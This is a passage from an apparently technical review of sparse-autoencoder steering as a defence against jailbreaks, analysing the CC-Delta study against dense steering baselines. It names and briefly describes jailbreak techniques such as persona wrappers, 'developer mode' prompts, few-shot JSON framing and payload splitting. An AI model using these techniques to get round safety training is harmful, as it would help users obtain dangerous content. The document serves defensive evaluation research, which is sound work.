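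*Causal Regularization* (2019), however, recommends stronger regularization (a penalty on large or numerous coefficients) than predictive accuracy alone would suggest when the aim is a causal model. For steering, that would mean keeping fewer features than the number that works best on known attacks. The paper offers this as a suggestion based on oversimplified assumptions. In the example with $H$ and $S$, keeping only one feature would leave the shortcut.

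### How much noise sparsity removes

Sparsity may also reduce random error, whether or not it favours causes. A difference of means has random error in every coordinate, so a vector with fewer free coordinates has less of it.

Assogba and colleagues built their steering vectors from 2,020 pairs: 404 harmful requests, each in five wrappers. The activations of Llama-3.1-8B, one of their four models, have 4,096 coordinates. Suppose that the difference within a pair has noise variance $s$ in each coordinate, and that this noise is independent between pairs. Averaging $n$ pairs reduces the variance to $s/n$, so the expected squared error of the whole vector is

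$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat v-v\rVert^2=\frac{d\,s}{n}=\frac{4096}{2020}\,s\approx 2.03\,s$$

For 100 features chosen in advance, with orthonormal directions and the same noise, the error is $100s/2020\approx 0.05s$, about 41 times smaller.

Whether this matters depends on the size of the true shift. If 100 features each shift by half a standard deviation, the squared length of the shift is $25s$, and the dense vector points about 16 degrees away from the right direction, which is probably tolerable. If the squared length is only $2s$, the dense vector is about 45 degrees off and the sparse one about 9. Noise reduction is therefore a strong explanation only if the shift in activations from jailbreaks is small compared with the variation between requests.

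The calculation also overstates the sparse vector's advantage because it assumes that researchers know the 100 features in advance. In practice, they have to choose them from 65,000 or more using the same data. A standard result for estimating a sparse vector with unknown non-zero positions puts the worst-case error at roughly $2ks\ln(F/k)/n$ for $k$ features out of $F$. With 100 features, this is $0.64s$, so the advantage falls from 41-fold to about threefold. With 500 features, it is $2.4s$, which is worse than the dense vector. The error may be smaller than this because features with large shifts are easy to identify, but a sparse vector with hundreds of features may be no less noisy than the dense one.

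65,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in a space of 4,096 dimensions. If the 100 chosen directions all had a cosine of 0.1 with each other, and their errors rose and fell together, the error would be $0.54s$ instead of $0.05s$. Dropping features that really shift adds an error that the dense vector doesn't have. The pairs are also not independent, because each request appears in five of them.

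The choice of basis still matters. Rotating all the activations rotates the difference of means with them, so the method gains nothing when the true shift involves only a few features. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) examines this kind of weakness in classification problems where only a few of the true weights are non-zero. It also analyses an alternative algorithm that writes each weight as a product of two numbers and trains both, which makes the result depend on the coordinates. An SAE can supply useful coordinates for such a method, but only if the shift is sparse in them.

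### More pairs do not replace more attacks

The noise calculation treats the average shift over the five training wrappers as the target. A defender cares about the shift under attacks in general. Suppose that attack $a$ produces the shift $v+b_a$, where $v$ is common to all attacks and the attack-specific part $b_a$ has mean zero and variance $t$ in each coordinate. With $A$ attacks and $n$ pairs in total, the expected squared error is

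$$d\left(\frac{t}{A}+\frac{s}{n}\right)$$

Collecting more pairs reduces only the term with $n$. The table uses $t=0.01s$, so the standard deviation between attacks is a tenth of that between pairs.

| Source of error | Dense, 4,096 coordinates | 100 features chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 2,020 pairs | 2.03s | 0.05s |
| Noise, 20,200 pairs | 0.20s | 0.005s |
| Sampling only 5 attacks | 8.2s | 0.2s |
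| Sampling 50 attacks | 0.82s | 0.02s |

Even this small variation between attacks adds four times as much error to the dense vector as noise does. Collecting ten times as many pairs from the same five wrappers would reduce the vector's total error from 10.2s to 8.4s, while spreading the original 2,020 pairs over 50 attack families would reduce it to 2.8s. The formula also assumes the five attacks are a random sample of attacks. Since all five are wrappers, they share some deviations, and adding more wrappers would not average these out.

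The sparse vector keeps its 41-fold advantage in every row only because the calculation fixes the features in advance. If researchers choose features that shift strongly in the same five attacks, they will favour features with a large attack-specific part. A feature that shifts by half a standard deviation in one wrapper and not at all in the other four has an average shift of 0.1 standard deviations. With 2,020 pairs, the standard error is about 0.022, so a pooled test would put the average 4.5 standard errors from zero, and more pairs would make it look even more significant. Sparse selection therefore removes attack-specific error spread thinly over many features, but can keep error concentrated in a few.

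Assogba and colleagues' ranking rule gives some protection against shortcuts. It scores each feature by its median shift over all pairs, which is zero if the feature stays unchanged in more than half of them. A feature therefore needs to shift in at least three of the five wrappers to rank highly. But four of the five training wrappers give the model a persona or a special mode, so a role-play feature could still rank highly.

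### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether networks that rely on shortcuts also learn the right features. In their main dataset, the task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images. They fine-tuned a standard image network and measured its accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background it classified worst. Accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when they replaced the background with plain grey. When the background always matched in training, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. So the network had learned to recognize the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

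To fix this, they kept the network's features and retrained only the last layer, on a small dataset in which all the groups were equally common. They used an $\ell_1$ penalty, which sets many weights to zero. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9% for the birds and from 46.9% to 88.3% for hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where gender was the shortcut. On two text datasets, it rose from 65.9% to 74.7% and from 55.6% to 70.1%. Average accuracy fell by about four to five points on three of the four datasets and by less than one point on the other.

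This partly supports the shared-cause explanation, because a language model that complies with a jailbreak may still compute the features needed to recognize it, and an SAE trained on the model's activations could then contain those features. But Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the right feature well when the shortcut was perfectly reliable in training and far simpler than the right feature.

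The retraining worked mainly because the balanced data broke the link between the shortcut and the label. The sparsity penalty was secondary. Kirichenko and colleagues added it to reduce noise, because the balanced dataset was small compared with the number of features. Balancing the data requires knowing what the shortcut is, so a defender can't do it without knowing which property of wrappers will be missing from the next attack.

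### Combining sparsity with invariance

Some methods add a limit on the number of features to invariant risk minimization (IRM). *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) shows why this might be necessary. A linear model with more features than training examples can fit every environment perfectly, so both the loss and the invariance penalty are zero even if the model uses only shortcuts and noise. Zhou, Lin and colleagues limit the size of the network throughout training. They assume that shortcut and random features far outnumber invariant ones, and argue that the limited network is too small to use all the shortcut and random features, so it has to use the invariant ones to reduce its loss.

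Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, corrected an error in that analysis and applied the limit only to the last layer. Limiting only the last layer is closer to choosing among the fixed features of an SAE. After each training step, their algorithm keeps the largest weights and sets the rest to zero.

Both papers also tested sparsity without the invariance penalty, so their results separate the two effects. The images contained an object or picture that determined the label, and a shortcut whose link to the label reversed in the test data. In the MNIST–CIFAR datasets, for example, the shortcut was a handwritten digit next to a photograph. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the same type of network.

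| Training method | Coloured objects (Zhou and colleagues) | MNIST–CIFAR (Zhou and colleagues) | MNIST–CIFAR (Du and Banerjee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6 | 39.5 | 44.9 |
| Ordinary, sparse | 54.4 | 40.1 | 44.8 |
| IRMv1 | 72.5 | 51.3 | 52.9 |
| IRMv1, sparse | 87.4 | 63.9 | 62.4 |
| Ordinary, shortcut removed | 87.9 | 83.7 | 77.9 |

Sparsity alone made almost no difference. The invariance penalty alone added 8 to 21 percentage points, and sparsity then added another 10 to 15. In another dataset, where the shortcut was the colour of a digit, Zhou and colleagues could predict the colour from their networks' learned features 89% of the time after IRM, but only 50% of the time, which is chance, after sparse IRM.

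The theory is consistent with these results. In the model that Du and Banerjee analyse, ordinary training fails to isolate the invariant features, with or without sparsity, even with unlimited data. Sparse IRM isolates them, and the number of examples it needs in each environment grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features, which is encouraging for dictionaries with 65,000 entries. But the guarantee requires the noise in the shortcuts to differ between environments, so it would not cover a shortcut that behaves identically in all five training wrappers.

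These tests are also unusually favourable, because the researchers built a shortcut into the data and made its strength differ between two training environments. The networks were not very sparse either. In Du and Banerjee's MNIST–CIFAR experiment, the sparse methods removed only 12% of the weights, whereas a defender who steers 100 of 65,000 features leaves out more than 99% of them.

### Tuned baselines on more realistic data

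On more natural data, gains from invariance mostly disappear. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialized methods on seven image datasets. Each dataset had several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and the task was to generalize to a domain absent from training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and held-out domain, and repeated the whole study three times. Average accuracy was 67.0% for ordinary training, 66.0% for IRM and 67.2% for the best method.

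Their version of ordinary training also scored 0.8 to 2 points higher on four datasets than the best published results they compared it with. They suspected that a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning were responsible. Steering experiments can have the same problem, since a sparse method can look better than a dense one because researchers tuned it more thoroughly.

How researchers choose settings also affects the results. On coloured digits, ordinary training and IRM both scored about 52% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the training domains. When they used data from the test domain, IRM rose to 70.2% and ordinary training to 58.5%. IRM's advantage therefore depended on information that nobody would have about a new domain. For steering, the corresponding settings are the strength and the number of features. Researchers who choose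 these using results on the held-out attacks are no longer strictly testing on unseen jailbreaks.

More recent benchmarks mostly agree. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on combinations of video, sound, text and other signals. They describe the gains from specialized methods as marginal. The best method beat ordinary training by only one point on sentiment analysis (66.6% to 65.6%), but by eight points on diagnosing motor faults (78.2% to 69.9%). No method was reliably good. The one with the highest average for recognizing kitchen activities from video and sound came last on motor faults, behind ordinary training. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), no alternative training objective was significantly better overall than ordinary training, and several were significantly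 worse in one of the two settings.

Larger pretrained models have reduced the problem on some older tests. On the dataset with photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached 85.7% with ordinary training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports 98.6% with a large pretrained model and a method that also uses information about the domain. That method's advantage over ordinary training tended to shrink as models grew. One likely reason is that the pretraining data already included many sketches and cartoons, so these domains were no longer new. Similarly, a jailbreak could be less new to a language model if its style appeared in the model's safety training.

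*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) gives two reasons why ordinary training so often outperforms methods that look for invariant features. The training environments usually don't determine which features are invariant, and the invariant features may predict poorly by themselves. The paper also analyses how much a few labelled examples from the new environment would help in linear regression with several candidate sets of features. With $n$ examples and $k$ candidate sets, no algorithm can reliably exploit the best set if its advantage is much smaller than $\log(k)/n$. Larger shifts in the data tend to produce larger advantages. So if sparse steering does select causes, its lead over dense steering should be greatest on the attacks that differ most from the training wrappers.

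### Which explanations the theory makes likely

The theory permits the shared-cause explanation, but sparsity alone does not make it likely. For it to hold, recognition of harm would have to depend on a few features, and most of the training wrappers could not share a strong shortcut. The selection-procedure explanation has better support, because sparse methods in these experiments avoided shortcuts only when something else, such as balanced data or a penalty across environments, exposed them. Both explanations could be true, since a good selection procedure could find the shared causes.

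Noise reduction probably helps somewhat when researchers steer tens of features, and less when they steer hundreds. Similarity between attacks could plausibly explain transfer in general, but if any reasonable direction transfers, dense steering should transfer too. A gap between sparse and dense steering would therefore require another explanation as well, or a poorly tuned dense baseline. This theory concerns prediction and doesn't cover broad suppression, which can be assessed only by experiments that also measure the effect on harmless requests.

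## The steering experiment with held-out jailbreaks

Assogba and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that sparse steering transfers better. Their method, Context-Conditioned Delta Steering (CC-Delta), selects features using five wrapper jailbreaks. On seven other attacks, it gave a better trade-off between safety and usefulness than ordinary dense steering in all four models they tested. Its selection rule also seems to require some agreement between attacks, which is roughly in line with the theory of invariant prediction. However, the sparse and dense methods in the study differ in more than the basis, and most of the top features they list have no obvious connection with harm.

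### From paired prompts to a steering vector

Each training example is a pair of prompts: a plain harmful request, and the same request inside a wrapper. CC-Delta locates the request's tokens in the wrapped prompt, allowing up to three mismatches at the edges, where the surrounding text can change how the tokenizer splits a word. An SAE encodes the activations at those tokens in both prompts. For each feature $f$ and pair $i$, the method averages the feature's strength over the request's tokens and takes the difference:

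$$d_f^{(i)}=\bar z_f(\text{plain}_i)-\bar z_f(\text{jailbreak}_i)$$

Both averages cover the same words, so any difference comes from the text around them. Persuasive rewrites can't supply training pairs because they don't repeat the request word for word.

The 404 requests in five wrappers give each feature 2,020 differences. CC-Delta discards any feature whose difference is non-zero in more than 95% of pairs, because Assogba and colleagues think such shifts reflect the templates or style of the dataset. It then runs a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on each remaining feature. This test drops the zeros, ranks the other differences by absolute size, and checks whether the positive or the negative differences have more of the high ranks than chance would explain.

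Testing 65,000 features at the 5% level would let through about 3,000 by luck alone. The method therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that false discoveries should make up no more than about 5% of the features that pass. The features that pass get a score:

$$R_f=\frac{|\mathrm{median}(d_f)|}{\mathrm{std}(d_f)+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the ratio stable. A high score means the typical shift is large compared with its variation between pairs. The defender keeps the $n$ features with the highest scores. At run time, CC-Delta adds $\alpha$ times each kept feature's mean difference to that feature's strength, at every token except special ones such as chat-format markers.

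This procedure doesn't use the model's answers. A wrapper that fails on half the requests counts as much as one that always works, and a feature can score highly without being related to refusal. Invariant causal prediction selects variables with a stable relation to the outcome, whereas CC-Delta selects features that wrapping shifts consistently. Such a feature could be part of how the jailbreak works, or it could equally be a side effect of putting any request, harmful or not, inside a long block of text.

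### The equivalent dense vector

Steering selected features amounts to adding one fixed vector, as the toy dictionary illustrated, and the algebra for CC-Delta shows what this depends on. Let $m$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks the selected features, and let $\Delta$ be the list of mean differences. Written out in full, the steered activation (the decoded features plus the reconstruction error) is

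$$\tilde h=\big[W_{\text{dec}}(z+\alpha\,m\odot\Delta)+b_{\text{dec}}\big]+\big[h-W_{\text{dec}}z-b_{\text{dec}}\big]=h+\alpha\,W_{\text{dec}}(m\odot\Delta)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The decoder is affine (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), so the terms in $z$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ cancel, leaving the same vector for every prompt. This also requires that CC-Delta not clip the shifted strengths at zero, because clipping would make the effect depend on which features were already active.

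The identity makes the comparison with dense steering more precise. Suppose a researcher takes the same matched tokens and computes an ordinary difference of means. That dense vector splits into three parts:

$$v_{\text{matched}}=\sum_{i\in S}\Delta_i d_i+\sum_{i\notin S}\Delta_i d_i+\overline{\Delta e}$$

The last term is the average change in the reconstruction error. CC-Delta keeps the sum over the selected features $S$ and deletes the rest. The sparse basis therefore matters only for deciding which parts of a dense vector to remove.

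Changing $\alpha$ alters the length of the vector, while changing $n$ alters its direction. Ordinary dense steering can adjust only the length, so tuning $n$ gives the sparse method an extra choice of directions.

Finally, CC-Delta steers the model equally strongly whether the prompt is a jailbreak or a request for a recipe. It can avoid disrupting harmless requests only if the vector affects the model less when the prompt contains nothing harmful.

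### What the score rewards

Assogba and colleagues chose the median because it resists outliers. The earlier point that a feature must shift in at least three of the five wrappers depends on whether the median includes differences of zero, which are common. In the SAE for Gemma-2-2B, for example, about 73 of the 65,000 features are active per token on average, so a 15-token request activates at most about 1,100 of them. For most features, nearly all the differences are exactly zero. If the median includes these zeros, a feature scores above zero only if it shifts in the same direction in at least half the pairs.

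The same rule applies across requests. A weapons feature that is active on a tenth of the requests has a median shift of zero, even if every wrapper switches it off. The table shows how the rule would treat five hypothetical features, each of which only ever shifts in one direction.

| Feature | Pairs with a shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active on every harmful request, weakened by all five wrappers | 100% | Discarded by the 95% filter |
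| Active on 80% of requests, weakened by all five wrappers | 80% | Positive score |
| Switched on by three persona wrappers | 60% | Positive score |
| Switched on by two "developer mode" wrappers | 40% | Score of zero |
| Active on weapons requests only, weakened by all five wrappers | 10% | Score of zero |

This is a crude invariance requirement. It would exclude a feature that responds to the wording of a single template, a kind of shortcut that a difference of means keeps. But it is only a majority vote across five wrappers, and the wrappers are not very independent. Two of them are versions of the same "developer mode" prompt, one with an added rant about the model's rules.

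The first row of the table is a problem for the shared-cause explanation. The ideal feature for a defender would activate on every harmful request and weaken under every attack. Changing the context of a request almost always changes an active feature at least slightly, so this feature would have a non-zero difference in nearly all pairs, and the 95% filter would remove it. The score also favours features just below the cutoff. If a feature shifts by a constant amount in a share $p$ of pairs and not at all in the others, its score is about $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2.0 at 60%, 2.5 at 80% and 4.6 at 95%, above which the filter removes the feature.

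The procedure would need changes to work on dense coordinates, because nearly every dense difference is non-zero and the 95% filter would discard all of them. A median of dense differences would still partly protect against a shift confined to one wrapper, but the dense method in the study uses a plain mean.

All this assumes that the median includes the zeros, which the paper doesn't specify. The Wilcoxon test drops them. If the score drops them too, there is no majority requirement. A feature that is active on five of the 404 plain requests, and that all five wrappers switch off, has 25 non-zero differences of the same sign. The exact one-sided p-value is $2^{-25}$, or about $3\times10^{-8}$, which is small enough to pass the correction for 131,000 features even if no other feature passes. The feature's score could then be very high.

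The method's tie-breaking rule suggests that the zeros are counted. Between features with identical scores, the method prefers the one with the lower p-value, then the one that is active more often. Scores computed from continuous numbers would rarely tie exactly unless many features had a median of zero. But if many do, the majority requirement stops applying once the defender steers more features than have a positive score, because the remaining places go to the features with the lowest p-values.

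### Attacks, models and rival defences

Assogba and colleagues took 808 harmful requests from two standard collections, 288 from StrongReject and 520 from AdvBench, and used half for training and half for testing. They put each request through twelve attacks from the literature, keeping only attacks that had succeeded at least 30% of the time on at least one of their models.

| Attack type | Used for training | Held out |
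|---|---|---|
| Wrappers | AIM (an amoral "Machiavellian" persona), Evil Confidant, two developer modes, Wikipedia article | Few Shot JSON |
| Rewrites | None | Payload splitting, five kinds of persuasion |

Few Shot JSON presents the request as the last entry in a dataset of inappropriate questions and asks the model to complete it. Assogba and colleagues held out this wrapper because its structure differs most from the others. Payload splitting breaks sensitive words into syllables and assigns them to variables.

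The four models were Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, all trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The team steered each model at one middle layer. For Gemma-2-9B this was layer 20, where Google DeepMind researchers have also tested probes for harmful intent.

The closest rival was contrastive activation addition (CAA), the difference-of-means method of Panickssery and colleagues. Assogba and colleagues adapted it to their data by averaging activations over all the tokens of each prompt, and applied it at the same layer as CC-Delta. The other dense rival, Linear Activation Transport (LinearAcT), fits a straight line for each activation coordinate:

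$$h_j\approx\omega_j\tilde h_j+\beta_j$$

Here $\tilde h_j$ is the coordinate's value on the jailbreak and $h_j$ is its value on the plain request. At run time, LinearAcT replaces each coordinate in every layer with the value on its line, so it can scale a coordinate as well as shift it.

The study measures safety with two automatic graders from StrongReject, which score how far a response fulfils the harmful request. The safety score is 100% minus their average score. The usefulness score combines MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects; IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit; and a fluency grade from another language model.

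### Safety at a fixed cost

Any steering method can reach a high safety score by making the model produce nonsense, which contains no harmful instructions and so is graded as safe. At the strongest settings in the February 2026 version of the study, CC-Delta scored about 99% for safety on all four models, but fluency fell to zero on two of them and to 6% and 20% on the others.

Assogba and colleagues therefore compared the methods, each at the safest setting that lowered none of the three usefulness scores by more than a chosen limit. The table gives the safety scores for a limit of ten percentage points, averaged over all twelve attacks. It also includes self-reminder, which has no setting to tune and adds a few sentences to the prompt asking the model to answer responsibly.

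| Model | No defence | CC-Delta | CAA | LinearAcT | Self-reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 56.2 | 60.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | none listed | 77.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 68.8 | 64.1 |

CC-Delta has the highest score of the three steering methods on every model, and it raises safety by 12 points on average, compared with 6 for CAA. But its lead over the better dense method on each model is only 2.9, 0.4, 6.7 and 1.6 points. On Qwen, LinearAcT comes within two points of CC-Delta and reduces average usefulness less (3.2 points against 5.3). On Gemma-2-9B, CAA is level with CC-Delta on safety and loses slightly less on IFEval.

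The smallest of these gaps is too small to distinguish from noise. A score between 0 and 100 has a standard deviation of at most 50, so an average over 4,848 independent test prompts could have a standard error of up to 0.7 points. But each request appears in twelve prompts, so the prompts are not independent and the uncertainty may well be larger.

The gap is widest on Llama, but part of it may come from the grid of steering strengths tested. Within the ten-point limit, the best CAA setting only moved safety from 67.5 to 67.4 and IFEval from 84.5 to 84.4, while CC-Delta lowered IFEval by 6.8 points. Assogba and colleagues describe the CAA results on Llama as changing in sharp jumps as the limit rises. Averaged over thousands of prompts, the effect of a vector should grow fairly smoothly with its strength, so their grid probably skipped useful settings between no effect and severe damage.

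Self-reminder also beat CC-Delta on Llama without lowering average usefulness. Circuit breakers, which fine-tune the model to disrupt its internal processing of harmful content, narrowly beat CC-Delta too, scoring 74.3 without lowering usefulness. However, they used about twice as much training data, and on the other three models they reduced fluency to almost nothing. These results show that sparse steering's advantage over dense steering on Llama is partly due to how badly dense steering did, but they don't bear on why sparse steering transfers.

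### Results on the held-out attacks

The twelve-attack averages mix familiar wrappers with new attacks, but Assogba and colleagues also plotted the two groups separately. On the held-out attacks, CC-Delta had a better trade-off than CAA on all four models. The gap was again largest on Llama, where usefulness collapsed when CAA was strong enough to block the new attacks.

Gemma-2-9B is the most informative case because CAA did better than CC-Delta on the five training wrappers but worse on the attacks that neither method had seen. CAA's lead on the training wrappers shows that its dense vector was not simply weak on this model. The shared-cause explanation predicts this reversal. A dense vector would keep signals peculiar to the training wrappers, which help on those wrappers and hurt elsewhere, while sparse selection would drop them. But noise reduction predicts much the same result, since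 any method that fits its training data less closely tends to do slightly worse on that data and better on new data.

The seven held-out attacks belong to only three families by a strict count: persuasion, payload splitting and the JSON dataset. Five of the seven are sets of persuasive rewrites, all written by one language model, a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for persuasion. These sets make up five-sevenths of the held-out prompts, so the held-out average mostly reflects results on persuasion.

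Even so, similarity between attacks is a poor explanation for this result. The rewrites contain neither the original wording of the request nor any of the training templates, and CC-Delta could not have used them for training. If the attacks are similar in how they affect the model rather than in their text, the similar-attacks explanation is hard to distinguish from the shared-cause explanation.

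In the conference version of the study, Assogba and colleagues report trade-offs comparable to or better than those of the dense defences across thirteen attacks. The version with twelve attacks includes neither adaptive attacks nor optimized suffixes such as those from GCG, so its results provide little evidence of how well steering works against an attacker who can search for prompts that evade the steering vector.

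### Removing parts of the method

The study's ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) all used Llama because the gap between CC-Delta and CAA was largest there. These ablations are directly relevant to the selection-procedure explanation.

| Tokens compared | Which parts of the difference remain | Result on Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Matched request tokens | Features chosen by the tests and score | Best trade-off |
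| All tokens | Features chosen by the tests and score | Usefulness falls faster, including on MMLU |
| All tokens | Features with the largest mean difference | Fluency and MMLU collapse |
| All tokens | The whole dense vector (CAA) | Abrupt loss of usefulness |
| Matched request tokens | The whole dense vector | Safety does not improve at any strength |

The sparse basis is not enough by itself. With all tokens and a simple ranking by size, sparse steering was useless as a defence, since it scored highly for safety only because it broke the model. This supports the selection-procedure explanation. The all-token averages include the wrapper's own words, and features for those words probably dominate the largest differences.

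But the procedure alone doesn't easily explain the last row. Token matching helped in the sparse basis and made the method fail in the dense one. By the decomposition above, the failed dense vector is the sum of the successful sparse vector, the unselected features and the reconstruction error, apart from differences in the tokens and settings used. Removing the unselected features and the error turned a vector that didn't improve safety into one that did. Assogba and colleagues suspect that the dense vector needs information from the jailbreak's other tokens. They may be right, but the sparse vector worked without that information.

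Random noise probably doesn't explain why the vector never improves safety. If the noise were spread evenly over thousands of dimensions, the defender would need a stronger vector, with stronger side effects, but safety should still rise eventually. A vector that never improves safety must contain something that consistently works against refusal, or at least cancels the useful part. The differences between the request's tokens in the two contexts presumably include many regular effects of context, such as their position in the prompt, so systematic contamination is more plausible than the random error in the noise-reduction explanation.

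The study omits two combinations. The first is matched tokens with features ranked by size, which would show how much the statistical selection adds once the wrapper's words are gone. The second is a dense vector built with a comparable selection rule, such as keeping only the coordinates or directions that shift consistently across wrappers. Without it, the study can't separate the value of the sparse basis from the value of choosing parts of a vector by their consistency. All three experiments also use the one model on which dense steering performed worst, and nobody knows whether token matching would ruin CAA on Gemma-2-9B, where CAA did well.

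### What the selected features respond to

Steering Llama needed comparatively few features, and Assogba and colleagues list the 25 with the highest scores. The feature labels come from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of descriptions that language models generate from text that activates each feature. The table shows six of the 25.

| Place | Label, shortened | Mean strength, plain request | Mean strength, jailbreak |
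|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legal issues about free speech and assembly | 11.9 | 2.7 |
| 2 | Punctuation in web links or citations | 11.1 | inactive |
| 3 | Music artists and their accomplishments | 11.0 | inactive |
| 4 | Health-conscious drinks | 10.9 | inactive |
| 9 | Interest or involvement in activities | 10.8 | 8.4 |
| 21 | Circular shapes | 10.9 | inactive |

Other labels include Java classes, a web framework and the word "aus". Neuronpedia has no activating text for four of the 25 features. Automatic labels are often wrong, and Assogba and colleagues point out that many example texts for the feature whose label refers to musicians mention danger or other sensitive topics. Still, almost none of the labels relate to weapons, crime or refusal.

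All 25 features are weaker in the jailbreaks than in the plain requests, and 19 of them never fire on the request's tokens inside any training jailbreak. Assogba and colleagues take this as a sign that jailbreaks often suppress existing features instead of introducing new ones. However, their score would favour suppressed features even if jailbreaks switched on as many features as they switched off, because each plain request appears in five pairs, once with each wrapper. A feature active only on the plain request therefore produces five differences in the same direction, while a feature that one wrapper switches on produces just one.

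Of the 25 features, 21 also have nearly the same mean strength on plain requests, between 10.7 and 11.1. Features that really tracked drinks, Java code and circles would be unlikely to fire so uniformly on harmful requests. It is more likely that most of them respond to a property the plain prompts share, and that their labels describe some other property or none.

Position is one candidate for that property, though nobody has tested it here. The request comes almost at the start of a plain prompt but can follow hundreds of words of template in a wrapped one. Features that react to unusual activations near the start of a prompt would therefore be on for plain requests and off for wrapped ones, whatever the request was about. Such artefacts are easier to imagine because the SAEs used for Llama were trained on the base model (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024, *Llama Scope*), while the defence steers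 the version trained to follow instructions. Features may respond to activations in the instruction-trained model that were rare in the base model.

A feature that signals "this request stands alone" would be a shortcut that five wrappers aren't enough to detect. Steering it might still work, because safety training teaches models to refuse plain harmful requests. A vector that makes any prompt look more like a plain request could therefore restore the refusal, even for a persuasive rewrite that had never suppressed that feature. The steering would then transfer, but that would not show that the attacks share a cause.

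The list can't rule out the shared-cause explanation either, because only the sum of the steered directions reaches the model. A sum of 25 badly labelled directions could still point along a direction the model uses to recognize harm.

### The cost in instruction-following

Within the ten-point limit, CC-Delta lowered IFEval scores by 9.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, 9.1 on Gemma-2-9B, 6.8 on Llama and 7.4 on Qwen. MMLU scores fell by less than three points on every model. These results compare well with those in the earlier paper *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), where amplifying refusal features blocked more jailbreaks but lowered scores on several benchmarks, even for safe inputs.

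Across settings, IFEval scores fell roughly linearly as safety rose. Assogba and colleagues see this as evidence that jailbreaking and instruction-following are closely linked. Their reading is a mild form of the broad-suppression explanation, in which the vector blocks jailbreaks partly by making the model less likely to follow elaborate instructions. Such instructions appear in all five training wrappers and in many ordinary prompts.

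The other two tests don't detect this well. The fluency test uses the model's responses to plain harmful requests, so a model that refused everything politely and grammatically would get full marks. MMLU measures whether the model still picks the right option, not whether it would agree to help with a task. Only IFEval requires useful free-form answers to harmless instructions, and its scores drop most consistently.

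The study reports no control using a harmless request inside a jailbreak wrapper, such as asking the "Machiavellian" persona for a bread recipe, either in choosing the features or in testing the defence. If wrapping the recipe request suppresses the same 25 features, they have little to do with harm. If the steered model refuses to give the recipe, it is reacting to the wrapper.

### Tuning

CC-Delta has two settings and CAA has one, so a search over CC-Delta's settings has more chances to find a good result. Assogba and colleagues present the extra setting as an advantage because it lets the defender adjust the trade-off in smaller steps. That is a fair argument for CC-Delta as a practical defence, but the extra setting confounds the comparison as evidence about sparse features, since a dense method with a second setting that changed the vector's direction might have closed some of the gap.

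The paper describes only training and test prompts. It doesn't say whether the researchers picked the steering strength and the number of features on separate prompts or on the test prompts that produced the reported scores. If they used the test prompts, all the methods benefit from hindsight, and CC-Delta probably benefits most because it has more settings to pick from. The held-out attacks would also no longer be strictly unseen, because the defender would have learned from the persuasive rewrites how many features to steer, though not which ones.

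The dense methods may have been at a disadvantage in other ways. CAA had to use CC-Delta's layer, and Hundia and colleagues found that the choice of layer could determine whether an effect was small or large. Assogba and colleagues applied LinearAcT at locations taken from earlier work on toxic text, which may not suit jailbreaks. Neither choice is unreasonable, and using the same layer keeps the comparison with CAA simple. But CC-Delta's margin over the better dense method is under three points on three of the four models, and modestly better tuning could erase it.

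## Other interventions compared

A lead of a few points found by one team needs independent confirmation. Four further studies steer SAE features, but none compares sparse and dense steering on held-out jailbreaks. O’Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, made Gemma-2-2B refuse more harmful requests. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether steering could make a model's answers include a chosen topic.

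| Study | Selection rule | Features steered | Dense steering baseline | Unseen jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Brien and colleagues | Active in one refusal, then most effective on 250 prompts | 1 | None | Multi-turn attacks |
| He and colleagues | Active for one side of the prompt pairs, never for the other | All that qualify | Difference of means | None, plain requests only |
| Wu and colleagues | Automatic label names the topic | 1 | Difference of means and others | None |
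| Jørgensen and Hansen | Activity matches topic tags on forum posts | 1 | Published scores only | None |

### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues started from the model's refusal of a single request, for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of that refusal. They then held candidate features at a high strength on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe prompts, and kept the one that raised refusals most consistently.

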